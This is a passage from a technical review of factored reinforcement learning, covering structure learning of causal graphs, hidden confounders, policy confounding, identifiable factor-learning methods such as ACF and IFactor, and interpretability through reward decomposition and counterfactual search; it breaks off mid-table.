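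They also prove a bound on how much data such a model needs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the accuracy term, an unstructured model needs |S|²|A| samples and the local model needs m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k), where k is the number of parts and m is the number of regions with their own graph. If |S|²|A| is 10¹² and there are four parts, the local model needs 16,000 samples with one region and 160,000 with a hundred regions.

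The saving could be lost if there are too many regions. Pitis and colleagues say that k objects allow k2ᵏ graphs, but this is the number of possible rules, each pairing one object with a set of parents. The number of graphs is 2 to the power k², which for five objects is about 34 million instead of 160. The saving therefore holds only if few of these graphs occur, or if the learner reuses a rule in every region where it applies. Billiards meets both conditions, because most contacts involve two balls and a ball that touches nothing always rolls the same way.

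*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns which state variables directly influence the reward and generates new transitions by swapping the others. These transitions are valid only if the swapped variables also don't influence the variables that are kept. In the one-way chain where only machine 10 produces reward, machine 9 has no direct effect on the reward, but swapping its status would make machine 10's next status wrong.

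### Rewards that need several parts at once

Parts with separate transitions can share a reward, as with the two robots and the fire. Suppose the two repairable machines each have an operator and earn 1 per step only when both work. If both are down, repairing both now is worth 9. Repairing only one now is worth 8.1, as is waiting a step and then repairing both. In the additive test, the values of repairing both and repairing neither total 17.1, while the values of the two single repairs total 16.2. These totals would be equal if the value were a sum of one term per machine, so it can't be split that way.

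This reward can also trap Lee and colleagues' method at a local optimum. If neither operator ever repairs anything, neither gains by being the only one to start.

Predictions about the future still split if the machines' random events are independent and each operator looks only at its own machine. The chance that both machines work t steps from now is then the product of the separate chances. For two working machines that each fail with probability 0.05 per step and never get repaired, it is 0.95ᵗ × 0.95ᵗ, and the pair is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9025) = 5.3. For thirty machines, we track thirty probabilities per step instead of a distribution over a billion states. Unlike the split for additive rewards, this one requires independence. If shared power cuts cause all the failures, the pair is worth 6.9.

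### Causes the agent can't see

When the weather affects several machines and is observed, the problem still splits, because each machine's abstract state can include the weather. If nobody records the weather, the machines seem to affect one another.

Suppose each day is calm or stormy with equal probability, and a working machine fails with probability 0.1 per step on calm days and 0.5 on stormy ones. Two machines start the day working, and after one step machine 2 still works. Machine 2 then fails at the next step with probability 39% if machine 1 has failed and 19% if machine 1 has survived. No cable connects the machines, but machine 1's failure is evidence of a storm. A learner that sees only the machines would draw an arrow from machine 1 to machine 2, and might reboot machine 1 to protect machine 2, which would not help machine 2.

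*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that observed trajectories are enough to identify the arrows into a variable if no unobserved variable influences both it and one of its possible causes. The method of Lee and colleagues relies on a similar assumption.

A hidden cause can also make sub-actions that don't interact appear to do so in records of other people's decisions. Suppose each of two drugs raises survival by 10 percentage points, whatever else the patient receives. Without drugs, 80% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones survive. Doctors see how ill each patient is but don't record it, and they give both drugs to severe cases and at most one to mild cases. The records then show 80% survival with no drug, 90% with one and 70% with both. The additive prediction for both is 100%, so the drugs seem to clash badly, and collecting more records the same way wouldn't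 correct the error.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that more data, memory and computation will not solve every decision problem. They describe methods for learning from recorded data when some causes may be unobserved.

Sometimes an agent can infer the hidden cause. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) models it as a context that changes over time and affects both transitions and rewards, like wind acting on a walking robot, and estimates it from recent states and actions. Inferring the weather would be easy on the network of thirty machines, because about 3 machines fail on the first step of a calm day and about 15 on the first step of a stormy one. The operators could then include the weather in each machine's state and solve nearly separate problems again. With two machines the estimate stays poor, so each operator has a reason to watch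 the other's machine.

Partial observation can make beliefs about different parts dependent, even if the parts have no common cause. Suppose two machines are independently up or down with equal probability, and a single alarm lights if at least one is down. When the alarm is on, machine 2 is down with probability 2/3. If the operator then learns that machine 1 works, machine 2 must be down. With a separate sensor for each machine, the operator's beliefs about them would stay independent.

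A problem can have both hidden states and a shared budget. *Integer programming for weakly coupled stochastic dynamic programs with partial information* (2020) shows that replacing the budget constraint with a penalty on resource use still splits such a problem into one partially observed problem per component. Together, these smaller problems give an upper bound on the total value.

### Variables that only look irrelevant

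In the previous cases, the link between parts is real or comes from outside. An agent's own behaviour can also make parts look independent when they are not.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In their example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location reveals which signal it saw. On these routes, the signal adds nothing to predictions of the next state or reward, so the agent can forget it. When ice is added to the middle of the maze and makes the agent slip from one path to the other, it goes to the wrong goal, even though a wandering agent could have reached the same positions in the original maze.

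*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a smaller case. A corridor has positions 0 to 6, with a key at 0 and a door at 6. The agent starts at position 2 and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key. A competent agent always fetches the key first, so it has the key whenever it is at position 3 or beyond. If it learns to act on position alone, it fails when it starts next to the door without the key.

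Suau finds that the agent's score for its actions affects whether it forms this habit. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the Q-value or the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. Let p be the share of the agent's visits to that situation that involve this exact state and action. The average is then p times the Q-value plus (1 − p) times the average over everything else, Q̃, so

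advantage = (1 − p)(Q − Q̃)

Common events therefore get small scores and rare ones get large scores. The table gives Suau's values at the door for an agent that represents only its position:

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at the door | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
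| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The corresponding Q-values are always 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent that learns from Q-values gets a full push towards "go right" every time it succeeds and none when it arrives without the key, so nothing teaches it to look at the key. With advantages, the push away from "go right" after a mistake is stronger than the push towards it after a success. As the agent improves, its successes stop changing the policy, so they don't erase what it learned from early mistakes.

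Averaged over unlimited samples, both scores give the same update. Advantages help only because real batches are small and contain few of the rare cases. They can't help with a situation that never occurs in training.

Suau trained agents with two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and PPO, on this corridor, the maze and a third small grid world, with ten runs per setting. Agents trained on advantages did well in the original tasks and in altered versions that forced them off their usual routes, while agents trained on Q-values did well only in the originals. Policies trained on advantages also responded more strongly to whether the agent had the key. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, as most PPO implementations do, removed the benefit. Suau suspects this rescaling is why PPO formed bad habits in the earlier study. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values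 in two of the three tasks but made little difference in the maze.

These three environments were built to expose the problem, and Suau makes no claims about larger ones. The theorem also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values from actual returns. The formula no longer holds if a network that already ignores the key also estimates the Q-values.

Looking for a split in an agent's own data carries the same danger, because data from a competent agent would suggest that the key can be left out of the state.

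### What to check before splitting

Some checks on the split need no data. If the rules forbid certain combinations of sub-actions, the sub-actions share a budget. If a reward term includes variables from two parts, those parts belong together, at least for planning.

Another check is to predict each part's next value twice, once from its own variables and sub-action and once with the other parts' variables added. If the second prediction is better, the split is suspect. *D3HRL* (2025) uses conditional-independence tests of this kind to find causal links, including links whose effects appear only after several steps. Averaging over all the data can hide rare interactions. If two robot arms touch in 1% of steps, a model of one arm that ignores the other will look almost perfect, so one should repeat the test using only states where the arms are close.

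If the test finds a link, an intervention can show whether it is causal. In the storm example, one could set machine 1's status by flipping a coin. Machine 2 would then fail at the second step with probability 24% whether machine 1 was on or off, which rules out a cable. Without interventions, one has to assume that all relevant causes are visible, as *D3HRL* explicitly does, and trajectories alone can't confirm that assumption.

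The test data should include random or deliberately varied behaviour to guard against habits. Another useful test is to start the trained agent in states it rarely reaches, as Suau did by placing it at the door without the key.

### Why approximate splits often work for a while

Real systems will often fail one of these checks by a small amount. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, explain why a split can still be useful when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that links are strong within each group of variables and close to zero between groups. Over short periods, each group behaves almost independently, while over long periods the groups affect one another only through a summary of each group.

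Their example is a building with well-insulated outer walls, moderately insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has one temperature. One can therefore treat each room separately when predicting the first few hours, and one temperature per room is enough to predict the following days.

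For an agent, the discount factor determines what counts as a short period. Suppose that at every step, whatever the state, there is a probability of at most ε that the parts interact in a way the split model leaves out. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and until then the two models agree. For a fixed policy, with rewards between 0 and 1, the error in value is then at most a fraction γε / (1 − γ + γε) of the largest possible value. With one interaction per thousand steps:

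| Discount factor | Steps that matter, roughly | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% |

The same split can therefore be harmless for an agent that looks ten steps ahead but useless for one that looks a thousand steps ahead. The second agent would do better to plan at two levels, solving a detailed problem inside each part and a small problem that tracks one summary per part.

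Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, relates the accuracy of Ando and Simon's approximation to the strongest link between groups and to properties of the groups themselves. A group that settles slowly internally is a poor candidate for a summary. According to *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, the approximation is useful from the time each group has nearly settled until the slow links between groups begin to dominate. Numerical work suggests that the approximation is reliable when this period is long.

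*Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the objection that in non-linear systems, small initial differences can become large ones later. The bound above still holds, because it already assumes the worst after the first interaction. But it covers links that act rarely, and a link can also be weak because it exerts a tiny force at every step. If the system doubles any disturbance at every step, a nudge of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about a metre in twenty steps. Billiard balls behave similarly, since each collision magnifies small errors in direction. A split that ignores a slight tilt of the table can predict the next shot well and still be wrong about where the balls end up after several collisions.

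## Can an agent find the factors itself?

An agent that already observes the right variables can learn which ones influence which, with proven limits on how much data this takes. Finding the variables in images is harder, because many sets of variables can predict equally well. Methods that use the agent's actions to choose among these sets have recovered individual variables in small test worlds, though only partly in the hardest one.

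### Testing sets of parents

In the ring of thirty machines, suppose a learner can see every machine's status but has no cabling plan. Even if it knows that each machine has two parents, it still has to choose among 435 possible pairs for each machine.

*Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) gave the first learner for this problem with a proven bound on how much data it needs. The learner uses the fact that adding variables to the true parents doesn't change the predictions. Machine 2's parents are machines 1 and 2. Suppose machine 2 is working, and machine 1 works half the time. The wrong pair, machines 2 and 3, predicts that machine 2 stays up with probability 0.71, the average of 0.95 and 0.475. Adding machine 1 splits this prediction back into 0.95 and 0.475, so the pair must be missing a parent. Adding any machine to the correct pair changes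 its predictions only by noise.

Rosenberg and Mansour's learner rejects a candidate set of parents if adding another candidate set changes any estimated probability by more than a margin, which shrinks as data comes in. A wrong set can pass this test, but only if adding the true parents barely changes its predictions, which means those predictions are already close to the true ones. The learner therefore ends up with sets that predict well but may not be the true parents.

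The agent also has to act while several candidate parent sets remain. If it planned optimistically for each combination of remaining sets separately, it would need about 10⁷⁹ plans at the start for thirty machines. Rosenberg and Mansour avoid this by making the choice of parent sets part of the action. In each state, the planner picks an action and, for each machine, the remaining set that gives the highest estimated value, so one call to the planner is enough.

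The margins are very cautious. With thirty machines, a million steps and 95% confidence, the rule needs about 9,000 visits to one row before it rejects the wrong pair above, whereas a few dozen observations would normally be enough to tell 0.95 from 0.71.

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, treat each candidate set as a weather forecaster. If a forecaster gives probability p and the true probability is q, the expected squared error is

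(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the one with the true probabilities has the lowest average error. In the example, the wrong pair's average error is 0.056 higher per step. The learner compares two forecasters only when their predictions differ noticeably, and it drops a forecaster that has lost enough comparisons. When all the remaining forecasters agree, the learner uses their prediction, even if it can't tell which of them is right.

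With k candidate sets, the method of Strehl and colleagues needs data proportional to k², while that of Diuk and colleagues needs data proportional to k, ignoring logarithms. For thirty machines with two parents each, that is about 435 times less data. They also prove that no method can do better than order k on the forecasting problem, because the situations may arrive in an order that exposes the bad forecasters one at a time.

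They tested the method on a ring of eight machines in which influence runs both ways, so each machine has three parents and there are 56 candidate parent sets. The method found the structure much faster than the earlier method, but a learner that had the graph from the start was faster still. On a stock-trading problem with six stocks, they could not measure any difference between the method and the learner that had the graph. However, they used the test problems themselves to tune how much data the method waits for.

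The number of candidate sets grows quickly with the number of parents. For thirty machines there are 142,506 sets of five parents and about 30 million sets of ten. Rosenberg and Mansour regard this growth as unavoidable, and point out that the tables for so many parents would be impractical anyway.

### When nobody knows the number of parents

These methods all need an upper limit on the number of parents, and the data they require grows exponentially with that limit, so setting it too high wastes data. *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2011) removes the need for a limit in problems where every policy can reach every state from every other.

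Their simpler version assumes a known order of relevance, such as the distance to each neighbour in a network. The learner keeps one model that uses no neighbours, one that uses the nearest, one that uses the nearest two, and so on. It chooses the smallest model for which any improvement from a larger model could be explained by noise. Without a known order, the learner needs a model for every subset of the variables, which means more than a billion models for thirty machines.

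Instead of the limit, the learner needs a planning horizon long enough that planning with any model that lacks a true parent gives a clearly worse return than the best policy. Chakraborty and Stone argue that the horizon is easier to guess, because guessing too high carries only a polynomial penalty. A cable that hardly affects the return would violate the condition, but they expect good results in practice if the horizon is long enough that good planning requires the important parents. Their learner beat that of Diuk and colleagues in two test problems.

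Other learners skip the search over graphs. Some grow a decision tree to predict each variable's next value, choosing which variables to test as the tree grows. This has worked in particular domains, but Chakraborty and Stone note that it comes with no bound on how much data it needs. Vigorito and Barto (2009) extended structure learning to continuous states and actions. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) keeps a joint probability distribution over graphs and tables. It found that learning the structure helped the agent learn faster even in domains with very weak structure.

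### Testing one arrow at a time

Neural methods usually test single arrows instead of whole parent sets. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, tests whether variable i helps predict the next value of variable j, given the action and all the other current variables. If so, there is an arrow from i to j. Thirty machines need 900 tests, however many parents each machine has.

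A table can't do this, because conditioning on every other variable would take a row for each of half a billion combinations. A neural network can, because it generalises across states. Wang and colleagues train one predictor per variable and hide some of its inputs with a mask, so the same predictor gives forecasts with and without variable i. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

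E[ log P(xⱼ′ | all current variables, a) − log P(xⱼ′ | all except xᵢ, a) ]

The learner keeps the arrow if this is large enough. On the ring, the result depends heavily on the data. Suppose again that machine 1 works half the time. While machine 2 is working, machine 1's status carries 0.22 bits of information about machine 2's next status. While machine 2 is down, machine 1's status carries only 0.003 bits, because a broken machine rarely recovers anyway. A learner given records from a mostly broken network could therefore miss a cable that matters a great deal in a healthy one.

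One test per arrow is enough only under certain assumptions. The learner must observe the full state, and the next values of the variables must be independent given the current state and action. The dynamics must also be faithful, meaning that every real arrow shows up as a statistical dependence. Two sensors that always agree break this last assumption. Each adds nothing once the model has the other, so the test drops both, even if one of them affects the next state. A habit such as always bringing the key to the door creates the same problem. Because the network only estimates the probabilities used in the test, the result also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

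The agent can look for data that corrects the graph. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how Wang and colleagues give the agent a bonus for transitions that a model with all the inputs predicts better than the sparse model does. Such transitions usually mean that the graph is missing an arrow.

Wang and colleagues then drop the variables that neither respond to actions nor influence variables that do, such as the time on a wall clock. This step needs no reward function, so one abstraction can serve many tasks, though not a task with a deadline, which would depend on the time.

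### Why prediction can't pick out the variables

Now suppose the agent sees only camera images of a point on a floor. The true variables are the point's horizontal position p and vertical position q. At each step the agent can push the point right, push it up, or do nothing, and both positions also receive independent Gaussian noise of equal variance.

A learner could describe the same point with coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (p − q)/√2:

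| Action | Average change in p and q | Average change in u and v |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Push right | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Push up | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |

Rotating independent Gaussian noise of equal variance doesn't change its distribution, so the noise in u is independent of the noise in v. Each rotated variable depends only on its own last value and the action. The rotated description is therefore a valid factored MDP that makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so it fits any data equally well. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make this point about learned representations in general, and cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that separating the underlying variables is impossible without some further assumption.

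One assumption that works is that each action changes few variables. In the table, each push changes only one of p and q but both u and v, so a learner that makes this assumption will choose p and q. Its choice depends on the agent's controls, however. If the two buttons pushed the point diagonally, the same learner would choose u and v.

Some other methods assume that the learner knows which variable each intervention changed. Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity (DMS), by Lachapelle and colleagues, searches for variables with few arrows among themselves and few from the actions.

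### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), a method from Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, looks for variables that the agent can control separately. It needs an action a₀ that does nothing, to show how the world changes by itself. Any variable that an action doesn't affect should behave as it does under a₀.

A neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of learned variables z. The model of the dynamics gives each variable its own score, or energy, and adds them up:

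P(z′ | z, a) ∝ exp( Σᵢ E(zᵢ′, a, z) )

ACF then compares how likely the next image is under an action with how likely it is under doing nothing. For pushing the point right, the log of this ratio is

log [ P(image′ | image, right) / P(image′ | image, nothing) ] = log [ P(p′ | p, right) / P(p′ | p, nothing) ]

Any distortion by the camera cancels because it affects the top and bottom of the ratio equally. The vertical position q also cancels, because pushing right doesn't change how it moves. With noise of standard deviation 1, the log ratio is (p′ − p) − 0.5, whatever happens to q. In the rotated variables, the same log ratio is 0.71 × (change in u + change in v) − 0.5, which depends on both u and v.

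The network learns from four losses:

| Loss | What the network has to do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | pick the real next state out of a batch | keep the information needed for prediction |
| Inverse | name the action, given the states before and after it | keep what actions change |
| Ratio | for each action, tell its transitions from those of the other actions | separate the variables |
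| Policy | predict which action the data contains in each state | correct for actions that are more common |

Allen and colleagues used forward and inverse losses to learn Markov abstractions, but these losses alone don't rule out a rotation of the factors. ACF also uses a policy loss because its classifier learns how common each action is. If the data contains three pushes to the right for every time the agent did nothing, the classifier's log-odds are too high by log 3, and the policy loss corrects for this. None of the losses requires the network to reconstruct the image.

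The ratio loss doesn't quite estimate the ratio in the formula. Suppose the data contains equal numbers of pushes right, pushes up and steps with no action, and the point has just moved one unit right with no vertical movement. The ratio for "right" against "nothing" is 1.65. But the classifier for "right" is trained to separate it from "up" as well as from "nothing", so its optimal odds are 1.65/(1 + 0.61) = 1.03. If the point had also moved up two units, the odds would be 1.65/(1 + 4.48) = 0.30. The score therefore depends on the vertical movement, which the ratio was supposed to remove. The inverse loss doesn't have this problem, because at its optimum the difference between two actions' scores is the correct log ratio, up to a term that doesn't depend on the next state. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the competition between actions is useful because it pushes each classifier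 towards a different variable.

### What the guarantee requires

Their theorem says that ACF identifies the controllable variables, up to their order and a relabelling of each one's values, under four conditions:

1. The true states form one connected, continuous region, and the camera maps them to images smoothly and without losing information.
2. Every variable has at least one action that makes it behave differently from doing nothing.
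3. The energies match the true log probabilities.
4. In the learned variables, each action differs from doing nothing in at most one variable.

The proof looks at how the log ratio changes when the next state changes slightly. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the learned variables with respect to the true ones. By the chain rule, for each action,

gradient in the true variables = Jᵀ × gradient in the learned variables

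If an action affects only one true variable, the left side has one nonzero entry. By condition 4, the gradient on the right also has one nonzero entry, say β in position r. The right side is β times row r of J, so that row has only one nonzero entry. If there is such an action for every true variable, every row of J has a single nonzero entry, so each learned variable depends on exactly one true variable. For the rotated point, both rows of J have two nonzero entries, so pushing right violates condition 4.

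This holds near one state. The region is connected, so if a learned variable followed p in one part of it and q in another, the nonzero entry in its row of J would have to pass through zero somewhere in between. J would not be invertible there, so the match is the same everywhere.

Condition 4 describes the trained network, not the world, so the theorem shows that a sparse solution is correct but not that training will find one. This also lets researchers check the condition without knowing the true variables.

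The theorem also doesn't cover most of the test problems. Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey have grid positions, so their states don't form a connected region. In Taxi, moving with a passenger on board changes two positions at once.

### How much it recovers

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues trained on 150,000 transitions per problem, using 32 × 32 pixel images, and repeated each run with five random seeds. To score a method, they predicted each true variable from each learned variable alone and measured R², the share of the variance explained. They then matched learned variables to true ones and averaged the R² of the matched pairs. A perfect method would have an R² of 1 for the matched pairs and 0 for all others.

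True variables can also predict one another, as the taxi predicts its passenger's position, so the journal version of 2026 subtracts what the other true variables already explain. These are its mean scores for matched pairs:

| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| Generalized contrastive learning (GCL) | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
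| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov abstractions | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

The theorem covers the states of only one of these problems, Grid2D, in which a point moves in a continuous plane. GCL does almost as well as ACF there. ACF's clearest advantage is in FourRooms, where the agent can turn, so moving forward changes either its horizontal or vertical position, depending on which way it faces. DMS, which assumes one fixed graph for all states, recovered nothing.

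In DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key and open a door. ACF has the highest score there for matched pairs, but it also has the highest score for a wrong pair, 0.709 against 0.457 for GCL, so at least one learned variable still carries a lot of information about a true variable matched to another learned variable. Part of the problem is the door's position, which the agent needs to know to open the door. This position is set at the start of each episode and no action can change it, so ACF's training does not encourage a separate variable for it. The preprint reports that the door's vertical coordinate is not identified.

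The researchers also removed parts of the method in DoorKey. These scores are the same in the preprint, so they predate the correction and aren't comparable with the table above:

| Version | Matched pairs | Off-diagonal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Forward and inverse losses only | 0.486 | 0.264 |
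| Without the policy loss | 0.463 | 0.230 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 | 0.103 |

The ratio loss implements the comparison between actions, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.057, and the reported ranges (±0.042 for the full method and ±0.077 without the loss) overlap. The preprint labels these ranges standard deviations, while the journal version labels the same numbers 95% confidence intervals. The model that sums one energy per variable seems to matter more. With only the forward and inverse losses, it reaches 0.486, whereas the original Markov abstraction method, which lacks this sum, has an uncorrected score of about 0.16.

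ACF also assumes that an action's effect is visible at the next step. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues list two open problems: delayed effects, which are common in continuous control, and hidden or partly blocked objects.

### Sorting variables by control and reward

Other methods sort the variables into groups and don't try to separate every one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, use four groups, defined by whether the last action directly changes a variable and whether the variable affects present or future reward. They illustrate the groups with driving a car:

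| Group | Example | Does IFactor's policy use it? | Does Denoised MDP's policy use it? | Does ACF aim to separate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, affects reward | the car's speed and position | yes | yes | yes |
| Not controllable, affects reward | other cars, weather | yes | no | no |
| Controllable, no effect on reward | music in the car | no | no | yes |
| Neither | distant scenery | no | no | no |

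IFactor, Liu and colleagues' method, and the earlier Denoised MDP differ in whether they let a policy ignore uncontrollable variables that affect the reward. Ignoring these variables is safe if they evolve independently of the controllable ones and only add their own term to the reward, because they then change every action's value by the same amount. Denoised MDP assumes this independence. But a driver has to brake when another car does, and other drivers react to how the driver's car behaves. Liu and colleagues therefore allow the groups of variables to influence one another, and argue that a policy needs every variable that affects the reward, directly or indirectly.

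"Controllable" has a narrow meaning here. In the ring, a machine without a reboot switch counts as uncontrollable, even though the agent can protect it by rebooting the preceding machine.

The reward-relevant variables are those that the backward procedure for dropping variables would keep, starting from the reward and adding parents. IFactor has to find them without a graph. Liu and colleagues show that a variable is reward-relevant exactly when it is still informative about the total future reward, given the latest actions and the previous values of the reward-relevant variables. The result assumes faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues' test does.

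IFactor's guarantee is weaker than ACF's in that it identifies each group of variables only as a whole. IFactor can separate the car from the traffic but may mix the car's speed with its position. Unlike ACF's guarantee, IFactor's also covers uncontrollable variables.

### Do learned factors improve the return?

The journal version of ACF includes one test of task reward, in Taxi. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues froze each learned representation, trained a transition and reward model on it, and let two simple planners choose actions. They tried both an ordinary model and a factored one, which required first running a structure-learning algorithm on the learned variables. Planning worked best with variables chosen by an expert, and ACF's variables consistently came second. The factored model did much better with ACF's variables than with those from the other learning methods.

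GCL had slightly lower prediction error than ACF but led to worse plans. The researchers suggest that GCL loses information the task needs. The representation with the lowest prediction error may therefore not be the best one for planning.

The test is narrow. The data already covered the whole space of states and actions, which an agent in a harder problem would first have to explore. No agent in the comparison learned to act directly from the images, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that finds factors does better than an ordinary deep agent with the same amount of experience. The test also uses a single task, so it doesn't measure generalisation.

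There is broader evidence that IFactor improves return. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on versions of two sets of simulated control tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk. These results support separating what matters for reward from what doesn't, but they don't show that separating individual variables helps.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also cite two earlier methods that aim at generalisation. DARLA (2017) trains a representation to keep variables apart so that an agent can transfer to new tasks without further training. TED (2023) makes agents more robust to irrelevant features that happen to correlate with relevant ones. DARLA learns its representation mainly by reconstructing images, which can't identify the true variables without further assumptions. Any benefit may therefore come from having a simpler representation rather than from finding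 the right factors.

Finding the true structure can even get in the way of earning reward. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) studies one-step decisions in which the agent sets some variables and the reward depends on an unknown subset of them, its parents. With no assumptions about the probability distributions, an agent can reach nearly the best possible worst-case regret without identifying the parents, and in some problems identifying them conflicts with minimizing regret. One reason is that, to find out whether a variable affects the reward, an agent may have to keep trying values it already expects to be bad.

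A bandit has no state that carries over between steps, so this result doesn't cancel the savings from known parents in an MDP. But Rosenberg and Mansour's regret bound holds even if their learner never finds the true graph.

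## Do factored representations make agents easier to interpret?

Factored representations let people ask more precise questions about an agent, but the quality of the variables limits the quality of the answers. In small studies, people who saw an agent's expected reward broken down by type judged its priorities more accurately. It is much less clear whether these breakdowns help people predict what the agent will do.

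Suppose the administrator of the four machines is a trained agent, and it reboots machine 1. A flat description shows only that this action has the highest Q-value in state 8. With named variables, one can switch machine 3 from working to down and see whether the choice changes. The sparse graph also shows that machine 2's next status can depend only on machines 1 and 2 and on the reboot. If the Q-function is a sum, one can see which term made the difference.

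### Comparing the parts of two actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis et al., 2019) explains an agent's choices by splitting the reward into types that people understand, such as fuel cost and crash penalty. The agent learns one Q-function per type and acts on their total. For any fixed policy this sum is exact, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Unlike a sum over sub-actions, it does not require the parts of the problem to be independent.

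Take again the two broken machines that share one repair per step and work forever once repaired. Suppose machine A earns 3 per step and costs 6 to repair, while machine B earns 2 and costs 2. At γ = 0.9, the agent compares repairing A now and B next with the reverse order:

| Reward type | A first | B first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's earnings | 27 | 24.3 | +2.7 |
| B's earnings | 16.2 | 18 | −1.8 |
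| A's repair cost | −6 | −5.4 | −0.6 |
| B's repair cost | −1.8 | −2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 35.4 | 34.9 | +0.5 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. It gets long when there are many reward types, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. This first keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of repairing A first add up to 2.4, so A's earnings alone are enough. It then keeps the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if the smallest of them were removed. Removing A's earnings leaves no advantages, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, B's earnings. The resulting explanation is that the agent repairs A first because the extra 2.7 from A outweighs the 1.8 it loses on B. It omits the repair costs. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) had earlier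 proposed a stricter version for factored MDPs, which gives longer explanations.

### When the parts mislead

The parts have to describe what the agent will really do. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each Q-function as if the agent would maximise that reward type alone. In the example, the two earnings terms are computed as if repairs were prompt, and the two cost terms as if there were no more repairs. Doing nothing then totals 24.3 + 16.2 + 0 + 0 = 40.5, against 40.3 for repairing B first and 37.2 for repairing A first, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

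Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same thing in a small grid world. An HRA agent stopped right below a treasure and kept walking into a wall, because its term for gold was calculated as if the agent could still collect gold elsewhere, and taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Their own method updates every part using the action with the highest total value. They prove that each part converges to its true value under the optimal policy when the values are stored in a table.

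They also used the breakdown to find two faults that a single Q-value would have hidden. A simulated lunar lander based its decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards (extra rewards that designers add to guide learning), even close to the ground, where the crash penalty should have mattered most. Some HRA agents predicted large positive totals for reward types that can only be negative, which the researchers traced to the numerical optimizer.

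A sum over sub-actions can mislead even when it describes the network's arithmetic perfectly. For the two drugs with an interaction of −1.5, a chart of the fitted parts would make each drug look mildly helpful and giving both look sensible, although giving just one is better for the patient.

### Changing one variable at a time

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by changing state variables and observing which action the policy then chooses. The method only requires querying a deterministic policy for its action in a given state, without access to the network's weights.

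The user first lists the variables and marks each as numerical, like a row number, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ over numerical variables |xⱼ − xⱼ′| + number of categorical variables that differ

Two states are neighbours if they are one unit apart. An explanation has two components:

- The **robustness region** of a state contains every state that one can reach by moving from neighbour to neighbour without the action ever changing.
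- The **minimal counterfactuals** are the nearest states in which the policy acts differently.

A breadth-first search finds both:

1. Put the starting state in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as at the start, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and go no further from there.
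5. Repeat until the queue is empty, then keep the boundary states closest to the start.

The search always finds the closest counterfactuals if every combination of variable values counts as a state. The agent takes the original action in every state nearer than the closest counterfactual, so the search can pass through those states to reach that counterfactual.

They tested the method on Taxi, where the state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The table compares three stages of training of one kind of agent (DQN):

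| Situation | Untrained | Half trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
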